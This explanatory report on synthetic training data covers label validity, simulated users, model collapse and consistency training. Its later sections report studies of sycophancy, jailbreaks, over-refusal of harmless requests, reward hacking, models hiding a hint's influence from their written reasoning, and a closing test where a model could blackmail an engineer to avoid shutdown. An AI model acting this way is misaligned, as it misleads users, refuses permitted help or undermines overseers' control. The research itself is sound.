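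People make mistakes too. In Tonni and colleagues' study, three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score for only 43 of them. In a smaller survey, average suspicion was higher when raters were told that most of the sentences were altered (2.60, up from 2.35), though the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### Filters that remove the wanted examples

Another common filtering method is to train a classifier on the seed examples and keep only the variants whose labels match its predictions. This works best when the variants resemble the seeds, but it can do serious harm when the developer is adding rare cases that the seeds lack.

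Models trained on MNLI mostly got under 10% right on pairs that break the word-overlap rule. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 such pairs, with 950 correctly labelled "not entailed" and 50 wrongly labelled "entailment". The predictions of a classifier that is right 10% of the time will match 95 of the correct labels and 45 of the wrong ones. A filter that keeps only the matching pairs therefore discards 90% of the good examples and raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%.

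Requiring high confidence does not solve the problem, because a model that relies on a shortcut can still be confident. Zhou and colleagues' own method, FlipDA, uses such a filter. It trains a classifier on the seeds, generates variants with and without changed labels, and, for each label, keeps the variants that the classifier gives the highest probability of having that label. They report large improvements on many tasks, so such filters can be useful. But they tested on ordinary examples from each task, and the improvements do not show that the filter keeps rare constructions.

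When the classifier disagrees with a variant's label, it is safer to check the variant than to delete it automatically. In the example above, people would review 860 pairs, which is practical for a set of that size. For a much larger set, they could review a random sample of the disagreements to find out whether most are faulty labels or useful counterexamples.

### Does it matter if a variant is unnatural?

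Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter, partly because they have different uses in mind. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that examples used to make a model more robust can contain invalid words and broken grammar, but that realistic attacks need correct grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly argue that an altered phishing email or fake news story does little harm if readers notice something is wrong.

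But many attackers don't need to write naturally. Chen and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Tonni and colleagues, give the example of someone trying to get an offensive message past an automatic filter. The message can look strange as long as people still understand the insult. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about illegal copies of documents, whose readers may know about the alterations and not care.

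Label validity matters in all these cases. For example, if an edit makes an insult harmless, a filter is right to let it through. Naturalness matters when the text also has to convince a person, or when a developer wants to know how a system will handle ordinary users. Representativeness matters for estimating how often ordinary users will meet an error. It matters much less when the concern is an attacker, who can send the same rare input thousands of times.

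Unnatural variants can still be useful for training. As described earlier, randomly deleting words can help a classifier even though the results read badly, and a developer who rejected every unnatural variant would lose that benefit. Testing a system only on such variants, however, would reveal little about its everyday performance.

### Deciding whether to accept a generated set

The studies above suggest a procedure that a small team can follow.

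1. **Decide what the variants are for and how many errors are acceptable.** A training set can often tolerate some wrong labels. In a test set with 12% wrong labels, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 88%.
2. **Draw a random sample after all filtering.** Take about 100 variants from each method, and sample important rare constructions separately. If a construction makes up 2% of the set, a general sample of 100 will contain only about two examples of it.
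3. **Mix the sample with the same number of real texts.** Hide the source and the intended label, and have at least two people label each text independently. Ask them separately whether a person wrote it.
4. **Estimate the error rate and its uncertainty.** Compare it with the rate for the real texts, because readers will disagree with some of those labels too.
5. **Look at a sample of what the filters removed.** If it contains many correct examples of the rare cases, change the filter.
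6. **Train with and without the variants, and test both models on real inputs.** Keep these inputs out of training and out of all decisions about the filters.

For the fourth step, suppose that k of the n sampled variants are bad, so the observed rate is p = k/n. An approximate 95% range for the true rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

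If 12 variants in a sample of 100 are bad, the plausible range for the true rate is about 7% to 20%. With 48 in 400, it narrows to about 9% to 16%. Even if none of 100 sampled variants is bad, the true rate could be almost 4%. The range accounts only for chance in which variants are sampled, so a mistake that all the readers make will not widen it.

Comparing variants with real texts can considerably change how much label disagreement is attributed to the edits. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, 28% of readers' labels for the variants differed from the expected ones, compared with 11% for the originals. The edits therefore account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

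The final test should include real examples of the problem the variants are meant to fix. Náplava and colleagues, for example, used uncorrected sentences from a translation website to test models trained on artificial errors. If real examples are scarce, a developer can search existing text for the relevant construction and have people label the results. Even 100 such examples can reveal a large improvement, although they are too few to reliably detect a change of two or three points.

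## Does text written by language models resemble what people write?

Language models usually write fluent text, but it is less varied than what people write. Models that imitate users also tend to be wordier, politer and more forthcoming than real users. Classifiers trained on generated text do slightly worse than those trained on real text at clear-cut tasks such as sorting news by topic, and often much worse at detecting sarcasm or humour. Including real examples in the prompt usually makes generated training data more useful, but it has not made simulated users more realistic.

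### Why fluent text can be unrepresentative

A set of film reviews can be fluent and correctly labelled but still unrepresentative. When a language model writes the reviews, one cause is how the program chooses each word. Under *top-p sampling*, it picks only from the most likely next words, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least p. Suppose a model continues "The acting was" with "terrible" 40% of the time, "bad" 25%, "wooden" 15% and other words 20%. At p = 0.5, the program keeps only "terrible" and "bad", and picks them 62% and 38% of the time. "Wooden" drops from 15% to zero.

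The model also fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as what a negative review complains about, and it may repeat the same few complaints. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) repeatedly prompted GPT-3.5 for "something more diverse" than its previous texts, but its output was still generally less varied than real data.

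The tone comes partly from training. Developers train assistants to be helpful and polite, and these habits persist when an assistant plays someone else. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants were worse at imitating users.

### Measuring diversity and distance

The *type-token ratio* is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The acting was terrible. The acting was bad." has five distinct words out of eight, a ratio of 0.63. "Wooden acting, and I wanted my money back" has eight out of eight, a ratio of 1. The ratio falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so it is only useful for comparing samples of similar length. It can also miss the loss of rare words. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) argues that capable models keep a broad vocabulary but use rare wording less often,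 so it also measures how steeply word frequency falls from common words to rare ones.

Diversity alone does not show whether text is realistic, since a list of random dictionary words would also have a ratio near 1. *Total variation distance* compares generated text with real text. If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and generated messages in category c, then

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c)-Q(c)|.$$

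Suppose 80% of real users' messages give a chatbot no feedback, 5% praise it and 15% complain. For simulated users, the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. The distance between the two mixes is ½(0.30 + 0.40 + 0.10) = 0.40, so 40% of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real mix. The result depends on the categories, and two sets of messages with a distance of zero can still differ in every other way.

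Measures of diversity also poorly predict which generator produces the best training data. *RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models as generators for 33 combinations of language and task, training a small classifier on each model's output and testing it on human-labelled text. Choosing by type-token ratio identified the best generator in three of the 33 cases. Choosing by the share of distinct word pairs did so in five, the same as random choice, and choosing the largest model did so in 12. The paper's own method identified the best generator in 20 cases. It trains a classifier on each generator's texts, tests it on the other generators' texts, and picks the generator whose classifier does best. This requires no human-labelled test set, although each generator still saw ten real examples per label.

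### Training on generated text and testing on real text

Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 texts per label for ten classification tasks. One version of the prompt gave only the setting, the label and a word limit. The other also included a few real examples, drawn at random from a tenth of the real training data. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on either generated texts or the same number of real ones, and tested the resulting models on real texts. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, on seven of the tasks.

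| Task | Real texts | Generated, no examples | Generated, with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| Spam messages | 98.8 | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 94.6 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Irony on Twitter | 73.9 | 63.6 | 81.9 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 90.3 | 51.2 | 64.8 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 61.7 | 87.0 |

The losses were modest on the first three tasks, which are among those that crowd workers judged more objective. They were much larger on most of the subjective tasks. Irony is an exception, because a classifier trained on generated texts based on real examples did better than one trained on the real texts. Li and colleagues think GPT-3.5 did not cover the full range of ways people express emotion or humour, and the generated texts did fall further short of real ones in diversity on subjective tasks than on objective ones.

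Subjectivity may explain only part of the 35-point loss. When crowd workers labelled a sample of the humour texts, their agreement was barely better than chance (0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Yet BERT matched the official labels 97% of the time after training on real data. It probably relied partly on cues other than humour, such as differences in style between the sources of the humorous and serious texts. GPT-3.5 would probably not have reproduced these differences without seeing examples, and their absence from its texts may account for part of the loss.

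### Generation with human review: WANLI

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, used GPT-3 to write a new inference dataset based on MNLI, and had people check the results. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI and picked seeds from the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the correct answer varied most during training. Earlier work had linked such examples to more robust models.
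2. They gave GPT-3 each seed along with four similar examples that had the same label, and had it write five new pairs following the same pattern.
3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most between stages of its training.
4. Two crowd workers reviewed each remaining pair. They could label it as it stood, revise it first or discard it.

One seed example pairs "She ducked and parried the blow" with "She ducked to miss the blow". From this and similar examples, GPT-3 wrote a new pair: "She stepped on the brake and the car came to a stop" and "She stepped on the brake to stop the car". The workers reviewed 118,724 pairs, and 107,885 of them entered the dataset.

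RoBERTa did better on all eight outside tests after training on WANLI than after training on MNLI, although WANLI's training set is about a quarter as large. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, and from 32.4% to 41.1% on pairs that people had written to fool earlier models. The gains were smaller on some tests closer to ordinary use, such as one based on questions people had typed into a search engine, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.2%. Adding WANLI to MNLI worked less well than using WANLI alone on seven of the eight tests.

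WANLI is not a representative sample of English. The seeds had equal numbers of each label, but only 15% of the finished pairs were contradictions, because GPT-3 had trouble producing them. The researchers also left out seeds from MNLI's telephone conversations, partly because the transcripts were not fluent enough.

The old shortcuts were weaker in the generated pairs, but new ones appeared. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 41.6% right on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large part of MNLI; guessing would get 33% on either. In WANLI, words such as "was" and "second" helped to predict the label, perhaps because the prompts differed slightly for each label.

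### Simulated users and real users

Developers increasingly test chatbots by having another language model play the user. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, summarised the task in each, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. The table shows averages per conversation, as well as total variation distances (in percent) for the feedback users gave and the personal details they revealed.

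| User | Words | Messages | Distance: feedback | Distance: personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 7.0 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 7.0 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 4.3 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 5.0 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona | 2,102 | 7.0 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

Real users wrote about 21 words per message, and GPT-5.2 wrote about 130. The simulated users mostly revealed more about themselves and gave more praise. Part of the difference in praise may come from the chatbots, because the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini while the real users had talked to other, often older, systems. UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, came closest to the real users in feedback and personal details. It had an advantage, since some of the 1,000 conversations came from the same collection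 as its training data.

A grammar checker found far fewer errors in simulated user messages from GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 than in real ones, but GPT-5.2's error rate was slightly higher than that of real users. However, *TRACER* (2026) found that typos, fillers and unfinished sentences were common in real dialogues and often missing from simulated ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison, in which people and simulated users talked to the same chatbot. In the study, 451 people role-played airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same role. Of the people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% contained polite wording, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. People often began with an incomplete request, while simulated customers tended to supply names, email addresses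 and order numbers at once.

The chatbot completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A company that tested only with simulated customers could overestimate how well its chatbot works. The people were role-playing too, so customers with real problems may be even harder to serve.

Tests with simulated users can underestimate a chatbot as well as overestimate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, judged by how often the chatbot succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. On the tasks where it had failed all five runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Some of this difference is probably chance, because tasks chosen for five failures in a row will tend to go better when repeated. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the rate with people was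 39.0%.

The simulation also represented some groups better than others. The chatbot's success rates with simulated users differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points from those with speakers of Standard American English, and by 20.3 points from those with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Simulated users may also disagree at the wrong moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) studied how people respond when a chatbot challenges their stated opinions. The main GPT-based simulator varied its rate of pushback far less than real users did, and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users.

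When Naous and colleagues simulated the user with UserLM instead of a prompted assistant, GPT-4o's performance on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They attribute the fall to more realistic messages, but a simulator that describes the task badly would also lower the score, so the fall does not prove that UserLM is more realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM resembled people less than most of the general-purpose models did, and it sometimes claimed to be the customer-service agent.

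A newer version, UserLM-2.0, does better. It was the best simulator tested in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), but it scored 28.2 percentage points below real conversations on naturalness and 8.0 points below them on covering the task. It also cost far less than GPT-5.6 Sol, at $0.11 rather than $205.20 per hundred conversations that met the study's standards.

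### What happens when models train on generated text repeatedly?

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety that can occur when each generation of models trains on text written by the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2024. According to Myakala and colleagues' summary of the research, rare but valid content disappears first, while the text stays fluent.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a construction occurs once in a corpus of 1,000 sentences. A model learns its rate of 0.1% perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them contains the construction is

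$$0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%.$$

Once the construction has disappeared, later models cannot learn it. If every generation repeats the process, the chance that it has disappeared is 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A construction in 10% of the sentences would almost certainly survive all ten rounds. Real generators can lose rare constructions faster, because methods such as top-p sampling exclude unlikely words.

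In this example, each generation's text replaces the text before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse can be avoided by keeping the real text and adding generated text to it. The example shows why. Let p be a construction's rate and n the number of sentences written per round. Chance introduces an error with variance p(1 − p)/n in each round. If new text replaces old text, these errors add up, and the variance after K rounds is about K times as large. If all the text is kept, the sentences from round k make up only one part in k + 1 of the corpus at that point, so their error counts for less. The total variance is about

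$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}<0.65\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

no matter how many rounds follow.

This limit covers only random error. If the generator never writes the construction, after ten rounds the data has one real occurrence in 11,000 sentences. Keeping the real data stops the construction from disappearing, but it still becomes 11 times rarer.

Later theoretical work has mixed results. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simplified statistical model when generated data fully replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results are compatible because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

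Most data augmentation involves a single round of generation, and the developer still has the original data. Repeated training on generated text is therefore a smaller concern than the generator leaving out rare wording in that one round.

### Rephrasing real text for pretraining

Generated text can also help to pretrain large language models, particularly when it is based on real documents. WRAP, a 2024 method, uses a language model to rewrite web pages in other styles, such as that of an encyclopaedia, and trains a new model on both the originals and the rewrites. BeyondWeb, from 2025, also rewrites web documents. Both papers report more efficient pretraining.

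Rephrasing probably loses less variety than writing from scratch, because the topics and facts come from many human authors. It can still remove slang, errors and unusual wording, which is a reason to keep the original pages in the training data.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training on generated text at large scale. The generated text covered a narrower range of word sequences, but training on it did not necessarily make models worse at predicting unseen text. With the right kind of generated text and proportion of natural text, the benefits could outweigh the lost variety. Textbook-style generated text, however, produced some of the patterns associated with model collapse, so warnings about collapse apply to some kinds of generated text more than others.

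### Which remedies work on real data?

Including **real seed texts** in the prompt is one of the best-supported ways to generate training data for classifiers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy on real test texts by an average of almost nine percentage points for both BERT and RoBERTa. The method requires some labelled data, which a developer could also train on directly. Pecher and colleagues found that the benefit of generating more texts from ten real examples soon levelled off.

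Including real examples in prompts has helped less with simulated users. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real people wrote 12.8. Prompts that asked for brevity or included short real messages changed averages such as length, but a classifier could still easily distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. Changing the model's weights closed the gap and removed a bias in the resulting evaluations. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, real examples also did not correct the GPT simulator's reactions, but a prompt that limited what the simulated user knew did help.

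**Personas** are descriptions of an imagined author, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes". In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, personas written for each task made all three prompted models wordier and less realistic in the personal details they revealed. GPT-5.2 went from 659 to 2,102 words per conversation. A model given a detailed biography may try to use all of it. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on the differences they had found between people and simulators. It made some habits more realistic but lowered GPT-5 mini's overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. That test covered only 50 tasks, so better personas may still work.

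**Attribute lists** tell the generator which topics, lengths or tones to use. As with templates, whoever writes the list has to think of what to include, and must also set realistic proportions. *CIEGAD* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead derives descriptions from real data. Its program groups similar texts within each class, has a language model describe each group using ten typical and ten unusual examples, and generates more text for small or sparse groups. The paper reports better classification on datasets with rare classes. But in Inoshita's 2026 comparison, described earlier, no language-model method significantly beat repeating well-chosen real examples.

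**Selecting for diversity** seems to help only when the texts are also coherent and show the intended behaviour. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, generated examples of toxic, sycophantic and inaccurate answers by adjusting a model's internal activity. They trained classifiers on these examples to detect such answers, then tested them on the original datasets' test sets. Stronger adjustments produced more of the target behaviour but less variety. Only 41 of 136 settings produced a better classifier than ordinary prompting did. A combined score for behaviour, coherence and diversity predicted success more consistently than one without diversity.

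**Human review** contributed to WANLI's success on outside tests, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Testing each step separately would have required collecting several large datasets. The workers revised only 3.5% of the pairs that were kept, so they probably helped mainly by supplying correct labels and discarding bad pairs. More rewriting might not have helped, because workers who revised freely in pilot tests often reintroduced the shortcuts that people had introduced when writing earlier inference datasets.

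## Can augmentation make an assistant behave the same way however a request is framed?

Augmentation can do this for the kinds of framing a developer trains on, and partly for others. *Consistency training* trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain one. It makes assistants less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or carry out a misleadingly framed harmful request. Some models trained this way also refuse harmless requests more often. The method assumes that the added text should not affect the response and that the model's response to the plain prompt is good, and both assumptions can be wrong.

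### Sycophancy as a failure of invariance

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiple-choice question about how inflation affects savings. The correct answer is D, that inflation discourages them. An assistant that answers D, but switches to C when the user adds "THE ANSWER IS C", is showing *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy.

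Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that sycophancy is hard to see in a single conversation, because each response can look reasonable alone. It shows only when someone compares responses to related prompts. They describe it as a failure of *invariance*. If f(x) is the model's response to a prompt x, and g is a change that should not matter, then

$$f(g(x))=f(x).$$

Swapping "he" and "she" in a training set aims at the same property. Other changes call for *equivariance*, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), meaning the response should change to match the edit. For example, if g turns a hostile film review into a favourable one, g′ reverses the label.

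### Training on the model's own response

Consistency training is older than chatbots. Xie and colleagues' 2019 method, for example, trained classifiers to make the same prediction for an unlabelled text and its back-translation. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, adapted the idea to an assistant's full responses:

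1. Take a plain prompt, such as the question about inflation.
2. Record the model's own response to it.
3. Add an irrelevant cue, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is C.
4. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

The altered prompt is a variant of the plain one, and the recorded response serves as its label, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. If x is the plain prompt, x̃ the altered one and θ₀ the model's settings before training, the loss is

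$$L_{\text{output}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde{x},\,y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x).$$

Here y_t is token t of the recorded response, and y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it. If the hint has reduced the model's probability for "D" to 20%, that token adds 1.6 to the loss. Raising the probability to 90% cuts this to 0.1.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. The suggested answer was chosen at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned a new shortcut of avoiding whatever the user suggests. They also trained a comparison model on the same kind of recorded responses, but with plain prompts.

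The table shows results on unfamiliar questions. For most cues, the figure is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of responses, it is how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training (%) | Comparison (%) | Consistency training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
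| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Across all eight untrained cues, the average fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the comparison model. Varied wording helped here too, as training used dozens of paraphrases of the user's suggestion, and with only one version the reduction on untrained cues was 20% instead of 37%. The model's sensitivity to the order of two responses hardly fell, perhaps because that prompt has no added text for the model to ignore. The model also became no more consistent when Chua and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, and this kind of inconsistency affects test scores too.

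The recorded response never mentions the hint, so this training may also discourage the model from mentioning a hint's influence. In a manual check of responses that followed the user's suggestion, GPT-3.5 mentioned the suggestion in 4% of cases and the trained model in none. The difference is small, but it matters to anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to detect such influence.

### Matching internal activity

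Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a version that trains the model's *activations*, the list of numbers that each layer produces for each token in a prompt. In a preliminary test on the small model Gemma 2 2B, they recorded the activations for a plain question and copied them into the model while it processed the same question with a hint from the user toward a wrong answer. The share of questions on which the model avoided that answer rose from 49% to 86%.

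They then trained the model to produce similar activations without the copying:

$$L_{\text{activation}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(\tilde{x})-h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here h is the list of activations at token t and layer ℓ, and the loss averages the squared distance between the two prompts' lists. Training on every token position was unstable, so the loss covers only the ending that the two prompts share. If the hint comes before the question, that ending is the question. After this training, Gemma 2 2B avoided the wrong answer 64% of the time, a gain less than half as large as the gain from copying.

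### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues applied both versions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate training runs for sycophancy and for *jailbreaks*, framings meant to get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They also trained on responses from older models. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Before training | Output version | Activation version | Older model's responses |
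|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 81.4 |
| Correct answers without a hint | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 66.4 |
| Harmful requests answered (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 11.2 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 | 87.5 |

The effect on sycophancy was small, partly because Gemini already resisted most hints. The open model Gemma 3 27B started at 67.8% and rose to 79.5% with the output version and 80.1% with the activation version.

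The output version nearly eliminated answers to harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse harmless ones, a problem called *over-refusal*. The choice of training data probably explains much of the over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one, so every target response was a refusal. The model could therefore lower its loss by refusing more often, just as a model trained on a challenge set in which nearly all examples have one label can lower its loss by giving that label more often. The obvious addition would be harmless requests in similar framings, with helpful responses as targets. Irpan and colleagues expect a suitable mixture to help but did not test one.

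The two sets of harmless requests contain 86 and 105 prompts, chosen because they look harmful. They show that over-refusal increased, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

A fixed training set can go out of date because the developer has changed its guidelines since the responses were written, or because the responses come from a weaker model. Fresh responses from the model itself avoid both problems. In the sycophancy experiment, training Gemini on responses from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy on plain questions by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. For harmful requests, the older responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is much closer to the model being trained. Training on these responses led it to answer more harmful requests than the output version did, but also more harmless ones.

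### Correcting responses as the model writes them

In the output version, the model trains on responses recorded in advance. It gets no practice at correcting the responses it would write after a hint has begun to mislead it. Han and colleagues instead have the model respond to the altered prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the plain prompt, then scores each token y_t of that response:

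$$\delta_t=\log p_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde{x},\,y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the model answers "C" after the hint. If it gives "C" a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 5%, then δ is about 2.5, and training makes "C" less likely. Researchers call this *on-policy* training because the model learns from its own current responses.

Across three open models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% after training with recorded responses and to 8.1% after on-policy training. Training with recorded responses also lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while on-policy training kept them within about seven points of the original. On-policy training needs more computation, though, because the model has to write new responses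 at every step.

The same procedure can add a missing concern as well as remove an unwanted influence. In one example, a parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes. The model in training sees only this request, while the frozen copy also sees a note that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, with an instruction to answer the question and not refuse. After on-policy training, the trained model warned about choking, as intended, but it also declined to give a recipe.

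### Other internal layers, and effects on other behaviour

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, treat each of these methods as a choice of what should match and how to measure the difference. They add a method for each of the two steps in a typical language model's layers: the *attention* step, which draws information from other tokens, and the *MLP* step, which processes each token separately.

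| Version | What should match | Measure of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Tokens of the response | Cross-entropy, the output loss above |
| Activation | Combined result after each layer | Squared distance |
| MLP | Numbers inside the MLP step | Difference in direction (cosine distance) |
| Attention | Share of attention on each token | Difference between two probability distributions (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |

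Averaged over five models, the attention version left about 2% of the original effect of hints on one sycophancy test, and the MLP version left 19%. Both beat the output version. But none of the four versions worked on another sycophancy test, from Anthropic, so success on multiple-choice hints may be weak evidence of success on flattery or agreement in open conversation.

Training on one problem also changed others, for better or worse. On Gemma 3 27B, output training with harmful requests cut the effect of sycophantic hints by 58%, but it did not reduce the share of harmful requests the model answered (51%, up from 49%). In another run, Gautam and colleagues trained the model to keep responding calmly when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Text resembling distress nearly disappeared, but the share of harmful requests answered rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest the model had learned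 to stay engaged under pressure, which is the wrong response when it should refuse.

### When the added text matters

Consistency training also has a label validity problem, because the recorded response is the wrong label if the added text changes what a good response would be.

In an example from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), the plain prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the altered one adds that the user will take significant risks for higher returns. The paper treats the added sentence as a cue to ignore. But a financial adviser should at least consider a client's attitude to risk, even if it may be right not to gamble with an emergency fund. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to disregard what users say about themselves.

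A user's suggested answer can be useful evidence. Suppose a model gives option D a 70% probability and the other three options 10% each, and the user suggests C. If users' suggestions are random, as in Chua and colleagues' training data, the model should ignore them. But if users name the correct answer 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, independently of the model's own errors, then C and D are equally likely, at about 44% each. Training on hints that are less reliable than those in real use therefore teaches a model to give users' suggestions too little weight. A developer may still want an assistant to give its independent view, but the developer has to make that choice about the assistant's behavior, because it can't be derived from the training data.

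Some tasks require a model to pay attention to the text that consistency training teaches it to ignore. Chua and colleagues' training lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that asked the model to repeat a user's mistakes.

### When the plain response is already bad

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is still consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training on correct answers or rewards. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed examples where the model responded badly to the plain prompt.

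Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven consistency methods to open models that they had first trained to have faults. To make the models sycophantic, they used about 20 examples in which a user correctly gave the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too, such as 8 for the numbers 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6).

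The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, over 20 runs per method. A negative number is an improvement.

| Fault | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Harmful behaviour that spread from narrow training | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Shortcuts in judging restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

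Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one prompt to the next and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, whereas attempts to exploit the scoring varied widely. Their evidence is indirect because they measured variation between a small and a large model, not between framings of the same prompt. They attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to their own models' responses to plain prompts, which were often already sycophantic. This can't fully explain the difference, because their sample plain prompt only asks for a calculation and offers no opinion to agree with.

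The danger also depends on when developers use consistency training. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without assistant training, but had almost no average effect (−0.2) in the versions with it. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for misbehaviour again afterwards.

### Training on quite different situations

Consistency training needs a known cue, so it can't directly cover situations the developer hasn't thought of. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that carries over to such situations. In their tests, they gave Anthropic's Claude models a goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

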